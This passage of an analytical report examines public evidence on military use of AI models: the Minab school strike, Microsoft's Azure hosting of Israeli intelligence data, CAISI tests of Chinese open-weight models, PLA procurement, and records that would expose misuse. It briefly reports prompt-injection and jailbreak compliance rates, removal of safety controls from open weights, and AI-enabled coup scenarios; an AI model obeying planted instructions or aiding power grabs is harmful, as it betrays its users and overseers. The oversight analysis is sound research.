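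This explanation doesn't require AI, because an officer with an equally old paper map could have made the same mistake, but it doesn't rule out a role for AI either. Maven may have passed the old entry along or ranked it highly. Claude may have had newer images and missed the fence, or nobody may have asked it. The public evidence fits all of these possibilities, which would call for different remedies.

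More than three months after the strike, Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in it. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept. His answer is consistent with Anthropic's sworn statements that it can't see prompts on military networks. According to Amnesty International USA, he also said the strike had not crossed Anthropic's limits because "a human made that final call, not Claude".

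The Next Web (2026) objected that he couldn't know the second thing without knowing the first. The objection is sound if he was claiming to know about this particular strike, but he may have been relying on the department's general assurance that people approve every strike, which is weaker evidence. Human approval would settle only whether the strike broke Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, so relying on ten-year-old data could fail that standard even if a person signed the order and no model took part.

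OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents. It draws on press coverage, includes a machine-generated summary, and notes that Claude's exact use is uncertain. Readers who see only the title might mistake it for a finding, and researchers who treat the entry as separate confirmation would be counting the same news stories twice.

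The Pentagon had still not released its investigation in June. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released it, Amnesty International USA reports. An investigator would also have to establish when the missile struck before matching the strike to any computer log. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but a father said he reached the school around 11:20 and was waiting outside when the missile hit. One of these times may be wrong, or there may have been more than one strike.

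Researchers could base a test on Minab by giving public models an outdated database entry and a recent satellite image, and counting how often the models detect that a military building has become a school. The result would help show whether such a model could catch this kind of error, but not whether any model had the chance to do so in February.

### How Microsoft's cloud came to store Palestinian phone calls

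The Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud, Azure, is the most complete public case of outsiders detecting a military use and a supplier acting on what they found. It began with a meeting in late 2021 between Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that by early 2022, engineers from Microsoft and the unit were building a separate area within Azure, where the unit stored recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft says that Nadella attended for only ten minutes and that the engagement was about cyber security.

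#### The first reports and the first review

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation published in February 2025, examined the Israeli military's use of Azure. Internal company data showed that in March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military's stored data had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024. An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance, which it could then cross-check with its own targeting systems.

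The data did not show which OpenAI models the military had used. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military, which bought the models through Microsoft. A developer can truthfully say that it has no contract with an army that is using its models heavily.

Microsoft declined to comment at the time. It first publicly acknowledged its work for the Israeli military nearly three months later, according to Fortune. In that statement, Microsoft (2025) said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in a government cloud run by other providers. The finding therefore covered only part of the ministry's computing. Google and Amazon have a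 $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government and military.

#### The second review

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more specific account, based on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian. The documents suggested that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands in July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters said they couldn't tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza.

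The Israeli military told +972 Magazine that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had. The denial was hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the defence ministry Azure cloud services and AI.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling on 15 August, with a technical consultancy to assist it. In September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They had not opened anything the ministry stored on Azure, because Microsoft promises customers not to do so in such investigations.

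Even so, the records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions held by a unit of the defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. He said the Guardian's sources outside Microsoft had information that the company couldn't access.

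Smith claimed less than some of the coverage. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* carried an Associated Press story stating that the review had determined that the unit used Microsoft's products for mass surveillance. Smith wrote that the review supported elements of the reporting. Storage and billing records can show that a customer kept a huge amount of data in the Netherlands and paid for translation, but not that the data consisted of civilians' phone calls. The evidence for that still comes from the journalists' sources and documents.

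The second review probably found what the first had missed partly because the article told investigators which unit and which country to look at. Microsoft called the new allegations "additional and precise". Staff in Israel may also have known more than headquarters. According to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*, a company inquiry examined whether the Israeli staff had fully informed the leadership. One of the intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that executives of the Israeli subsidiary could easily have worked out what the files were.

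#### What changed after the withdrawal

The withdrawal probably did little to stop the surveillance. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* repeats the Guardian's report that Unit 8200 had hastily moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands after the article, perhaps to Amazon. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the military would lose no operational ability. Microsoft wouldn't say how it would stop the army from doing the same work through its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

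In June 2026 Microsoft closed the matter with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the findings unchanged. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. It had also opened a channel for staff to report misuse anonymously. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the data and that the summary left out the departures from Microsoft Israel.

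The interest in clearances suggests that Microsoft may have had a problem that OpenAI could also face. OpenAI's engineers at the Pentagon have clearances that may stop them from telling the company about misuse.

Public tests were more useful here than in the American cases, but only for predicting errors. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its speech recognition model, can output words that nobody said, and anyone could have tested how well such models handle Arabic phone calls. No such test could have revealed that Unit 8200 was storing a population's calls, because that depends mostly on storage capacity and permission.

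### Why the same method would fail on a classified network

Microsoft could investigate because it ran the computers and billed for them. The table compares its position with Anthropic's.

| | Microsoft and the Israeli military | Anthropic and Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the computers | Microsoft, partly in Europe | The department and its contractors |
| What the company can measure | Storage, spending and use of AI services | Very little after delivery |
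| Whether it can read the content | It promises not to | It can't |
| Whether it can cut the customer off | Yes, and it did so in part | It can only withhold the next model |

Lawfare concludes from the Microsoft case that private companies may use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. That seems right for a commercial cloud. Claude Gov has no such switch, and OpenAI's cloud service for the Pentagon falls in between, depending on what its blacked-out terms allow.

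A supplier can also have more to fear from its own government than from a foreign customer. Microsoft, an American company, cut off part of Israel's army, and Israel had little power to punish it. When Anthropic only insisted on keeping two limits in its dealings with the US government, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Even a company that could see everything its own government did with a model would have strong reasons to stay quiet.

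The location of the computers also affects whether a court can intervene. Israel's justice ministry warned in 2022 that storing intelligence in foreign data centres created a risk of lawsuits, and that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting services. A European court or regulator could at least try to enforce an order against a data centre in the Netherlands. But an American agency that used a frontier model against a German telephone company would presumably work from American classified networks, where no European order would have any effect.

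### How much weight to give leaks and press reports

The four cases took very different lengths of time to surface.

| Use | First press account | What a named official or company has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Capture of Maduro | Within six weeks | Use of Claude in an active operation, which very probably means this one |
| Iran campaign | Within three days | Maven's role in planning strikes, and Claude's presence on Maven |
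| Minab school | Less than two weeks, for the outdated data | Nothing about Claude |
| Unit 8200's storage on Azure | About three and a half years after the work began | Use of Azure storage and AI services |

Journalists quickly reported the two operations. Both were publicly visible, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had made Claude newsworthy. A secret break-in at a telephone company would be more like the Unit 8200 project, which stayed out of the news for years even though it involved civilian engineers and corporate paperwork.

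The absence of press reports is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer puts the chance of an American AI-assisted operation against the German company at 20%. If journalists would by now have uncovered half of such operations, the lack of reports lowers the estimate to about 11%. If they would have uncovered only one in ten, the estimate falls to about 18%.

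Most of the American evidence also comes from a handful of anonymous people. Fortune, The Intercept, Olson and many others repeat the Journal's report on Iran, so the large number of articles doesn't make the evidence much stronger. Repetition can make a claim sound firmer, though. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) said that two unnamed sources had "confirmed" the use of Claude in Iran, while noting that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model. The Journal, the Post and Bloomberg may have spoken to different people, which would make their agreement stronger evidence, but readers can't check whether they did.

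Anonymous sources may also have had motives for talking. The Maduro story appeared two weeks before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. Someone at the department might have wanted to show that the company's objections were hindering operations, and someone sympathetic to Anthropic might have wanted to show how much the military needed Claude. The story could be true in either case, but the source's motive could have affected which details came out.

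The evidence is better in the Israeli case. The reporters had internal documents as well as interviews. Microsoft first said publicly that it had found nothing, but later confirmed part of their account from its own files. Such an admission deserves more trust than a denial because a company rarely gains from making one.

Newspapers are also much more interested in raids and bombed schools than in paperwork. If Kahn is right that much of the Pentagon's work consists of briefing papers and forms, the published cases are a very unrepresentative sample. They show that the military has used Claude in lethal operations, but not how much of its use is in such operations. Leaks also depend on somebody being unhappy enough to talk. Microsoft employees protested against the Israeli contracts, and more than a dozen lost their jobs or were arrested. Employees who approve of their government's wars will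 probably leak less about misuse in them.

The hardest problem is working out what the model contributed. One Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. Investigators can identify such translation errors by comparing the translation with the original recording. To do the same for Minab, they would need to know what information, if any, Claude received about the school and what it returned.

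## What outsiders know about the Chinese military's use of public models

Most of what the public knows about Claude's part in American operations came from insiders who talked to reporters. Outsiders have almost no such sources in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. But the PLA publishes many of its requests to suppliers, and several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, two advantages that outsiders lack in the American case. Anyone can therefore download a model that a Chinese unit has asked for by name.

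### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works with American developers and also assesses what it calls "adversary" systems, including how widely people use them and whether they contain backdoors, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly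 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI's later evaluations include those of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI, 2025) and, in April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). In July 2026 it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* and, with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

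| Model | Developer | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old; cyber ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts; averaged 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models |

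CAISI's announcement of the first DeepSeek results doesn't mention military versions, and neither do its reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISI came closest to measuring use by counting downloads of DeepSeek's models, which had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but download counts don't identify the users.

The White House reportedly ordered in June 2026 that CAISI's assessments not be published, but assessments of Chinese models still came out. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results appeared in July, and NIST lists an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

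CAISI has a stake in these results. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". For V4 Pro, though, CAISI sensibly committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro roughly level with two-month-old American models, but CAISI thinks DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made the model look better than it is. UK AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months in cyber ability, based on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An overseer could reasonably assume that a Chinese military unit can get the cyber abilities of an American model about half a year old by downloading a file.

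CAISI's tests of downloaded models come closer to military conditions than any public test of an American frontier product. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers without added filters, to match how someone hosting the model would run it. If a PLA unit ran the same weights unaltered, the model would have the same abilities and built-in refusals. The unit might compress the model to a different degree, shrinking it to run on less hardware, but CAISI's checks suggested that the compression CAISI used made little difference.

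GLM-5.2's refusals wouldn't hinder a military hacker much. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser's software without a stated malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent similar work either. Chinese officers may therefore not need a special "minimal refusal" version for some offensive tasks. In EdgeRunner's test of soldiers' questions more generally, DeepSeek R1 refused far less often than GPT-5.2.

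### What the PLA asks companies to build

Researchers have learned much more about the PLA's intentions from its own procurement documents. The largest published study is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Kahn works. It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The three researchers found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese.

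Some of the requests were for systems to forecast unrest from news and social media, detect American ships and submarines, support targeting and generate deepfakes. One was for software that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to recognise people by their gait and to recover deleted data.

But "AI-related" here includes computer vision, virtual reality and factory robots, so the total of 9,000 doesn't measure demand for language models. The period also ends just before DeepSeek's R1 model became popular in early 2025.

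Later studies looked for particular models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a report from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly asked for DeepSeek-based tools. The PLA's procurement site carries about 25,000 notices a day, so even a hundred such documents would be roughly one in 45,000 of the notices from that period.

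Reuters investigated the same subject and received Jamestown's report early, but its reported count is lower. According to DroneXL (2025), Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek in 2025 and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The two counts may cover different documents, but both are small and DeepSeek is mentioned most often in both.

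The most specific examples come from McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on thousands of procurement documents from about three years:

| Date | What a PLA unit asked for | Model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for modelling radar and infrared signatures | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B |
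| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and comparison of images | DeepSeek |
| Not given | A control system for a group of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek |
| Not given | A model for "psychological attack" and propaganda systems | DeepSeek |

The numbers in "DeepSeek-70B" and "Qwen-32B" are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. Outsiders can use them to narrow down which download the laboratory meant. The Pentagon has not published this much detail about its own models.

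The March notice, from a unit in Anhui Province, is the closest Chinese counterpart to the German telephone company example. It shows that the unit wanted software with offensive functions. But the project's title refers to building professional skills, so its purpose was most likely training. The notice is not evidence that anyone attacked a real company.

### Requests, awards and delivered systems

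A request for proposals shows what a unit wanted, and sometimes what it was willing to pay. Most of the budgets in the CSET study were relatively small, and many schedules ran only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the units were experimenting and prototyping.

Award notices are better evidence, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analysed 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years, which went to 1,560 organisations. There were about a third as many awards as the 9,000 requests, but the PLA may have bought a different share of what it asked for, because it may not publish every award and the researchers may have sorted the two sets of documents differently.

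An award can also be for hardware rather than a model. Cheung and Lau list Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company, among the main winners of DeepSeek-related business, but the contracts they describe, worth tens of millions of renminbi, were all for hardware. Buyers can run DeepSeek on such hardware, but they can also run other programs.

There is little evidence that suppliers have delivered public models to the PLA. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judges that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence work. This judgement is based on a Chinese defence contractor's claim to have supplied a model for analysing public information. Haver warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate. The contractor could also attract attention by mentioning DeepSeek, which was fashionable in 2025.

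The evidence of use is firmer just outside the PLA. A senior engineer at the state-owned institute that designed the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek, which he praised as a source of new methods for aeronautical research. Cheung and Lau also report that some military pilot projects are under way, but they call adoption "nascent". McFaul and Bresnick go further at one point, writing that the PLA is "deploying" Chinese commercial models, though they concede that procurement documents don't show how widely it has adopted them. They argue for tighter limits on chip exports in the same article, which they published as a congressional committee prepared to consider such limits.

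Chinese military researchers have doubts about the models. Cheung and Lau cite analysts at a PLA artillery academy and other defence institutes who found that R1 was too large for small drones and that the smaller V3 was prone to unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others complained that tests used very small samples. These papers are useful to an overseer because the researchers had no obvious reason to understate the models' abilities. They are also among the few published assessments by military specialists of how a particular public model performs on military tasks, although outsiders can't see the underlying tests.

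The Chinese papers are more explicit about domestic surveillance than anything American agencies publish. Police journals describe using DeepSeek with video systems to analyse faces, vehicles and crowd behaviour, and to predict trouble. Most of these applications are pilots, and Cheung and Lau write that police mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents. However, the book they cite for that came out in 2024, before the police adopted the model, so it can't support the claim. The journals show that police researchers want to use a public model for surveillance and that some forces have begun to try, but not whether anyone has used it to identify protest organisers.

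### What published weights change

When a developer publishes a model's weights, foreign testers need no legal right to examine the model and no consent from the developer or its government. The need for such a right or consent keeps UK AISI and the European Commission from testing Claude Gov. UK AISI and CAISI had a milder access problem with Kimi K3, which they tested before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

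The same openness also helps an army that downloads the model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users of a model such as GLM-5.2 can remove its safety controls and retrain it for particular tasks, which customers of Claude or ChatGPT can't do by themselves. CAISI did not test any version with the refusals removed, and it describes its safeguards results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

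Developers of public models would have little to report to an overseer, even if they wanted to help. DeepSeek didn't answer Reuters' questions about military use and Alibaba declined to comment, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. If a PLA unit downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own computers, DeepSeek might truthfully say that the unit wasn't a customer. Anthropic at least knows that it supplied Claude Gov to the Pentagon.

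The PLA can use foreign models in the same way. Haver describes a June 2024 paper in which researchers from two institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities retrained Llama 13B, from the American company Meta, for military intelligence based on public sources. They considered existing language models unsuitable for direct use in this work because the models invent facts. Outsiders know about the retrained model because the researchers wrote about it. Testing the public Llama would not have revealed that the military version existed.

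It's also hard to know how much such retraining adds. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 the same design as GLM-5.2 and improved it through more extensive further training, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). An army could try the same in private, though it would probably have fewer skilled people than Z.ai. A state-owned Chinese defence institute proposed training a military model on reports from human sources, intercepted communications and other secret intelligence in a December 2024 patent application, but the application doesn't show that anybody built the model.

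### Why the useful evidence differs between the two countries

| What an overseer wants to know | Best evidence on the United States | Best evidence on China |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the military has | Court records and officials' statements; exact weights unknown | Procurement notices, some detailed enough to match to a download |
| What the model can do | Tests of public models, if the weights are similar | Tests of the downloaded weights |
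| What it refuses | A few contract terms and court findings | Tests of the unaltered download; nothing on retrained copies |
| What the military wants it for | Contracts and Hegseth's memorandum | Procurement notices, patents and papers |
| What the military has done with it | Press reports, partly confirmed by officials | A contractor's claim and reports of pilots |

Outsiders can learn more from tests of public models about China's military versions than about America's, mainly because the weights of the underlying models are published. The tests reveal almost nothing about how either country uses its versions. Public knowledge of the two countries differs most on military operations. Journalists tied Claude to a raid and a war, and a named official later confirmed parts of their accounts. There seems to be no comparable public report of a Chinese operation involving a language model. China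 wasn't fighting a war in these years, so there was less to report. It also has had no equivalent of the lawsuit in which Anthropic's officers described Claude Gov under oath.

The PLA publishes the notices because it wants bids from companies outside the traditional defence industry, which have to know what it wants. It could keep publishing them for that reason, but it doesn't have to leave them online. Probasco and colleagues write that the requests they studied are no longer accessible, and they don't cite individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers can't easily check their examples. A foreign government that relies on this evidence would be wise to save copies of the notices as they appear.

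## Which records would reveal misuse

Procurement notices can show what an army wanted, and downloaded weights can show what its model can do. Misuse happens later, when somebody gives the model a task and acts on the answer. To find proof of it, an investigator can ask, for each misuse described in the opening section, who would have had to make a written record.

### Tracing three misuses back to their records

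Suppose an intelligence office buys phone location records for everyone in an American city and has a model combine them each night with web browsing records it also bought. If the model is OpenAI's, this breaks the company's public limit on mass domestic surveillance, even if the law allows it. The work would leave an invoice for the data, a permission for the model to read the database, a written nightly instruction, and usage logs of searches that cover thousands of people and name no suspect. The permission is probably the most revealing of these records, because it stays in place for months and the model can't monitor residents without their data.

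Approval logs could also show whether officers were skipping their checks before a strike. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems that enable authoritarian practices, found that human oversight fails when users don't comply with it. Suppose software proposes 80 targets and an officer approves them all in 20 minutes, or one every 15 seconds, under a policy that requires human judgment. An investigator would want the time of each approval and a record of whether the officer opened the images behind the recommendation. Speed alone proves little, since a team may have studied the same targets for months beforehand, so the investigator would also need the history of each target file.

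Misuse against political opponents is the hardest to recognise from a single request. An official might ask a model which of 5,000 named people would be easiest to prosecute for tax offences, and never mention politics. The office would breach the constitutional protection of speech if it chose those people for their political activity. If 60% of them had organised protests, compared with 3% of all taxpayers with similar irregularities, the tax offences wouldn't explain the choice. To make that comparison, an investigator needs records of the people the office passed over as well as those it picked.

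*From Democracies to Autocracies* also describes how authorities combine administrative records for law enforcement and political punishment, and encode traits that identify members of vulnerable groups. A database that joins tax files to donations and protest attendance, or that has a field for ethnicity, would be a warning sign even before anyone had searched it.

If the US government used an AI model to break into a German telephone company, it would leave records of the model's connection to attack tools, logs of the commands the model ran, and a signed authorisation. These records would prove that the operation happened, but they would not settle whether it was misuse, because the authorisation would probably make it lawful under US law.

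### Which model the agency had

**A list of all model versions and the networks they run on** would show where a model could have done the work. Probably nobody outside the host government has a complete list. A developer knows what it delivered, a cloud provider or contractor knows what it hosts, and only the agency can see all its suppliers. Without the list, an overseer might examine one company's model, find nothing wrong, and clear an agency that had used another company's model.

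For each version, the list should give the commercial model it is based on, the operator and the date of the last update. It could also include a fingerprint, a short code that anyone with the weights can compute and that changes if the weights do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends taking a fingerprint immediately after training, mainly to catch tampering. Comparing fingerprints would also show whether two agencies run identical copies.

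The list should also cover the developer's own premises. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to an unreleased model and begin to use it to gain power for themselves. Officials could also ask a friendly company to run a sensitive task on such a model, and a list limited to government networks would miss that use.

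*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose **how each version was derived**, stating whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one and whether it is a further-trained or distilled variant (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one). Outsiders could then infer what safety training the model probably had. That inference is weaker for a government version, because later training can change refusals drastically, as EdgeRunner's experiments showed. The developer's record also ends at delivery. If a contractor or the agency retrains the model afterwards, only they know how, and an overseer without their records might blame the developer for behaviour that the later training caused.

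**The version's test results** show what officials knew. Suppose the department's testers found that a model mistook schools for military buildings in one case out of 20, and a commander used it without extra checks. An investigator who saw only the strike might call it an unforeseeable accident, but the test report would show that somebody had accepted a known risk, which matters under the law of armed conflict. The department and its cloud companies hold these results for Claude Gov. There may be fewer of them in future, since the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

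### What the model could reach and was told to do

**Filters and standing instructions** would show whether the software waits for a person before it acts, and what criteria it uses to rank people or targets. The platform contractor or the agency usually writes the instructions, while a developer that runs its own filters in the cloud holds their settings. Without these records, an overseer could mistake an agency's order for a tendency of the model. If a model ranks protest organisers above other suspects, the cause might be its training or a sentence that an official added to its instructions. An investigator needs every past version, because anyone with access can change an instruction in seconds and change it back.

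**Connected tools and data** determine most of the harm a model can do. Without these connections, a model that never refuses can write a plan, but it can't read a city's phone records or send coordinates to an aircraft. The agency and its platform contractors hold the record of these connections, and developers may never see it. An overseer without that record would tend to judge the danger by the model's test scores. In the Minab case, the record would show whether Claude received the outdated database entry, the newer images, or nothing about the school.

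**Contract terms**, which both the developer and the agency have, help to decide whether a lawful act was still misuse. Without them, an overseer reading the logs might clear a surveillance project that broke a company's terms. An overseer who has only one company's contract could wrongly conclude that the agency can't do something another supplier allows.

### What people did with it

**Usage logs** come closest to proving misuse. A useful log records each request and answer, the files the model retrieved, the time, and the user's office and duties. The log must include the answer because repeating the request may produce a different one, as often happened in the experiments on nuclear escalation. The department's side holds the logs for Claude Gov, but it is unclear who holds them for OpenAI's models.

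Forethought argues that some misuse is visible only over many sessions, because much of it resembles legal work, and recommends reviewing patterns of activity together with the user's role. For example, if one office had sent 15,000 prompts about protest organisers among the 50 million on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would miss all of them about three times in four. A reviewer who sorted the prompts by office could find them in an afternoon. Without logs, an overseer would know that an agency had the means to misuse a model, but not whether it had done so.

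**Legal approvals**, held by government lawyers and senior officials, show who knew about a search and the official reason for it. An investigator can compare that reason with the people the search actually covered. An overseer who found a log of unlawful searches but not the approval for them might blame one analyst for a programme that a minister had signed, or mistake a disagreement about the law for secret wrongdoing.

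**Incident reports** are of limited use here because they normally cover failures, such as a theft of model weights or an agent that exceeded its orders. When an official makes an abusive request and the model does exactly what was asked, there is no incident to report. A lack of incident reports is therefore weak evidence of good conduct. Staff complaints are the exception because they can reveal this kind of abuse, and agencies, contractors and developers all receive them.

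**Compute use**, meaning how much processing each office's requests consumed, is available to whoever runs the machines and can expose very large-scale work. A model that read 1,000 tokens a day about each of 300 million residents would process 300 billion tokens daily. Reading 20,000 tokens about each of 5,000 protest organisers would take 100 million, which UK AISI allowed for a single attempt at one of its cyber tests. Compute records might therefore reveal the nationwide programme, but would almost certainly not reveal the work on organisers. An agency could also hide most of the larger job by filtering the data with ordinary software and giving the model only the flagged material.

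The table sets out what each record could show about the three misuses.

| Record | Mass surveillance of residents | Strikes without human judgment | Use against domestic opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions and networks | Which offices could run a model on bulk data | Whether a targeting platform has a model | Whether a police or security unit has one |
| Derivation | Little | Further training on target data | Further training on political or ethnic traits |
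| Test results | Known errors in matching identities | Known errors in telling civilian sites from military ones | Known bias against a group |
| Filters and instructions | Standing orders to search everyone | Whether the software waits for approval | The criteria for ranking people |
| Tools and data | Access to bulk records: the best early sign | Links from the model to weapons | Tax, donation and protest records in one place |
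| Contract terms | Whether the project broke a promise | Which human control the parties required | Whether they barred automated decisions about people |
| Usage logs | Searches with no named suspect | Seconds per approval, and evidence opened | Where the names came from: the best proof |
| Incident reports | Little, if officials ordered it | Failures and near misses | Little, unless staff complain |
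| Legal approvals | The claimed authority for buying the data | The review of the weapon and of the strike | Whether any suspicion came before the search |
| Compute use | A large, steady load | Little | Almost nothing |

### What published proposals would require

Most of the detailed proposals for disclosure concern AI developers' use of their own models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that such use needs special rules because a model kept inside the company doesn't produce the signals that outsiders can observe from one on public sale. Classified use has the same problem. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts a public model as an internal one if the company's own copy has enhanced capabilities, expanded access or reduced safety filters. That definition would also work for government versions, since it would cover a version with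 looser filters even if its weights were identical to the public one's.

Charnock and colleagues group the disclosures they propose under capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Companies would report, for example, how many employees can use an internal model, how long it works without human steering, which uses they prohibit, and what share of their computing goes to it, averaged over a month. The scheme suits a company that both builds and uses the model. For a government version, the developer could fill in most of the capabilities section, but the agency would have to answer nearly all the questions about usage. A foreign overseer that adopted the scheme would therefore need two reports for each version, one from the developer and one from the agency.

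Forethought addresses state misuse more directly. It studies how a small group, including a head of state, could seize power with AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber attack. Today's models fall short of that in most respects, but sorting a list of protesters doesn't require that level of ability. Forethought wants AI projects to share their models' capabilities, specifications for how the models should behave, their safeguards, and "who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute". Officials, legislators from all major parties, AI safety institutes and auditors would see the details, and the public would see redacted versions. Forethought would also include allied countries where possible. It concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections while seizing power, which is a serious weakness when the leader's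 own conduct is in question.

American legislators have proposed rules specifically for the Pentagon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is the most useful model for an overseer because it specifies the records. Before the Pentagon could put a "high-consequence" application into operation, an official ranked under secretary or higher, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to confirm in writing that it had passed testing and legal review. The Pentagon would also need logs good enough for an investigation. High-consequence uses include support for lethal targeting and cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems, so an attack on a German telephone company would count. But one signature could cover hundreds of operations, because officials would approve the application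 rather than each operation.

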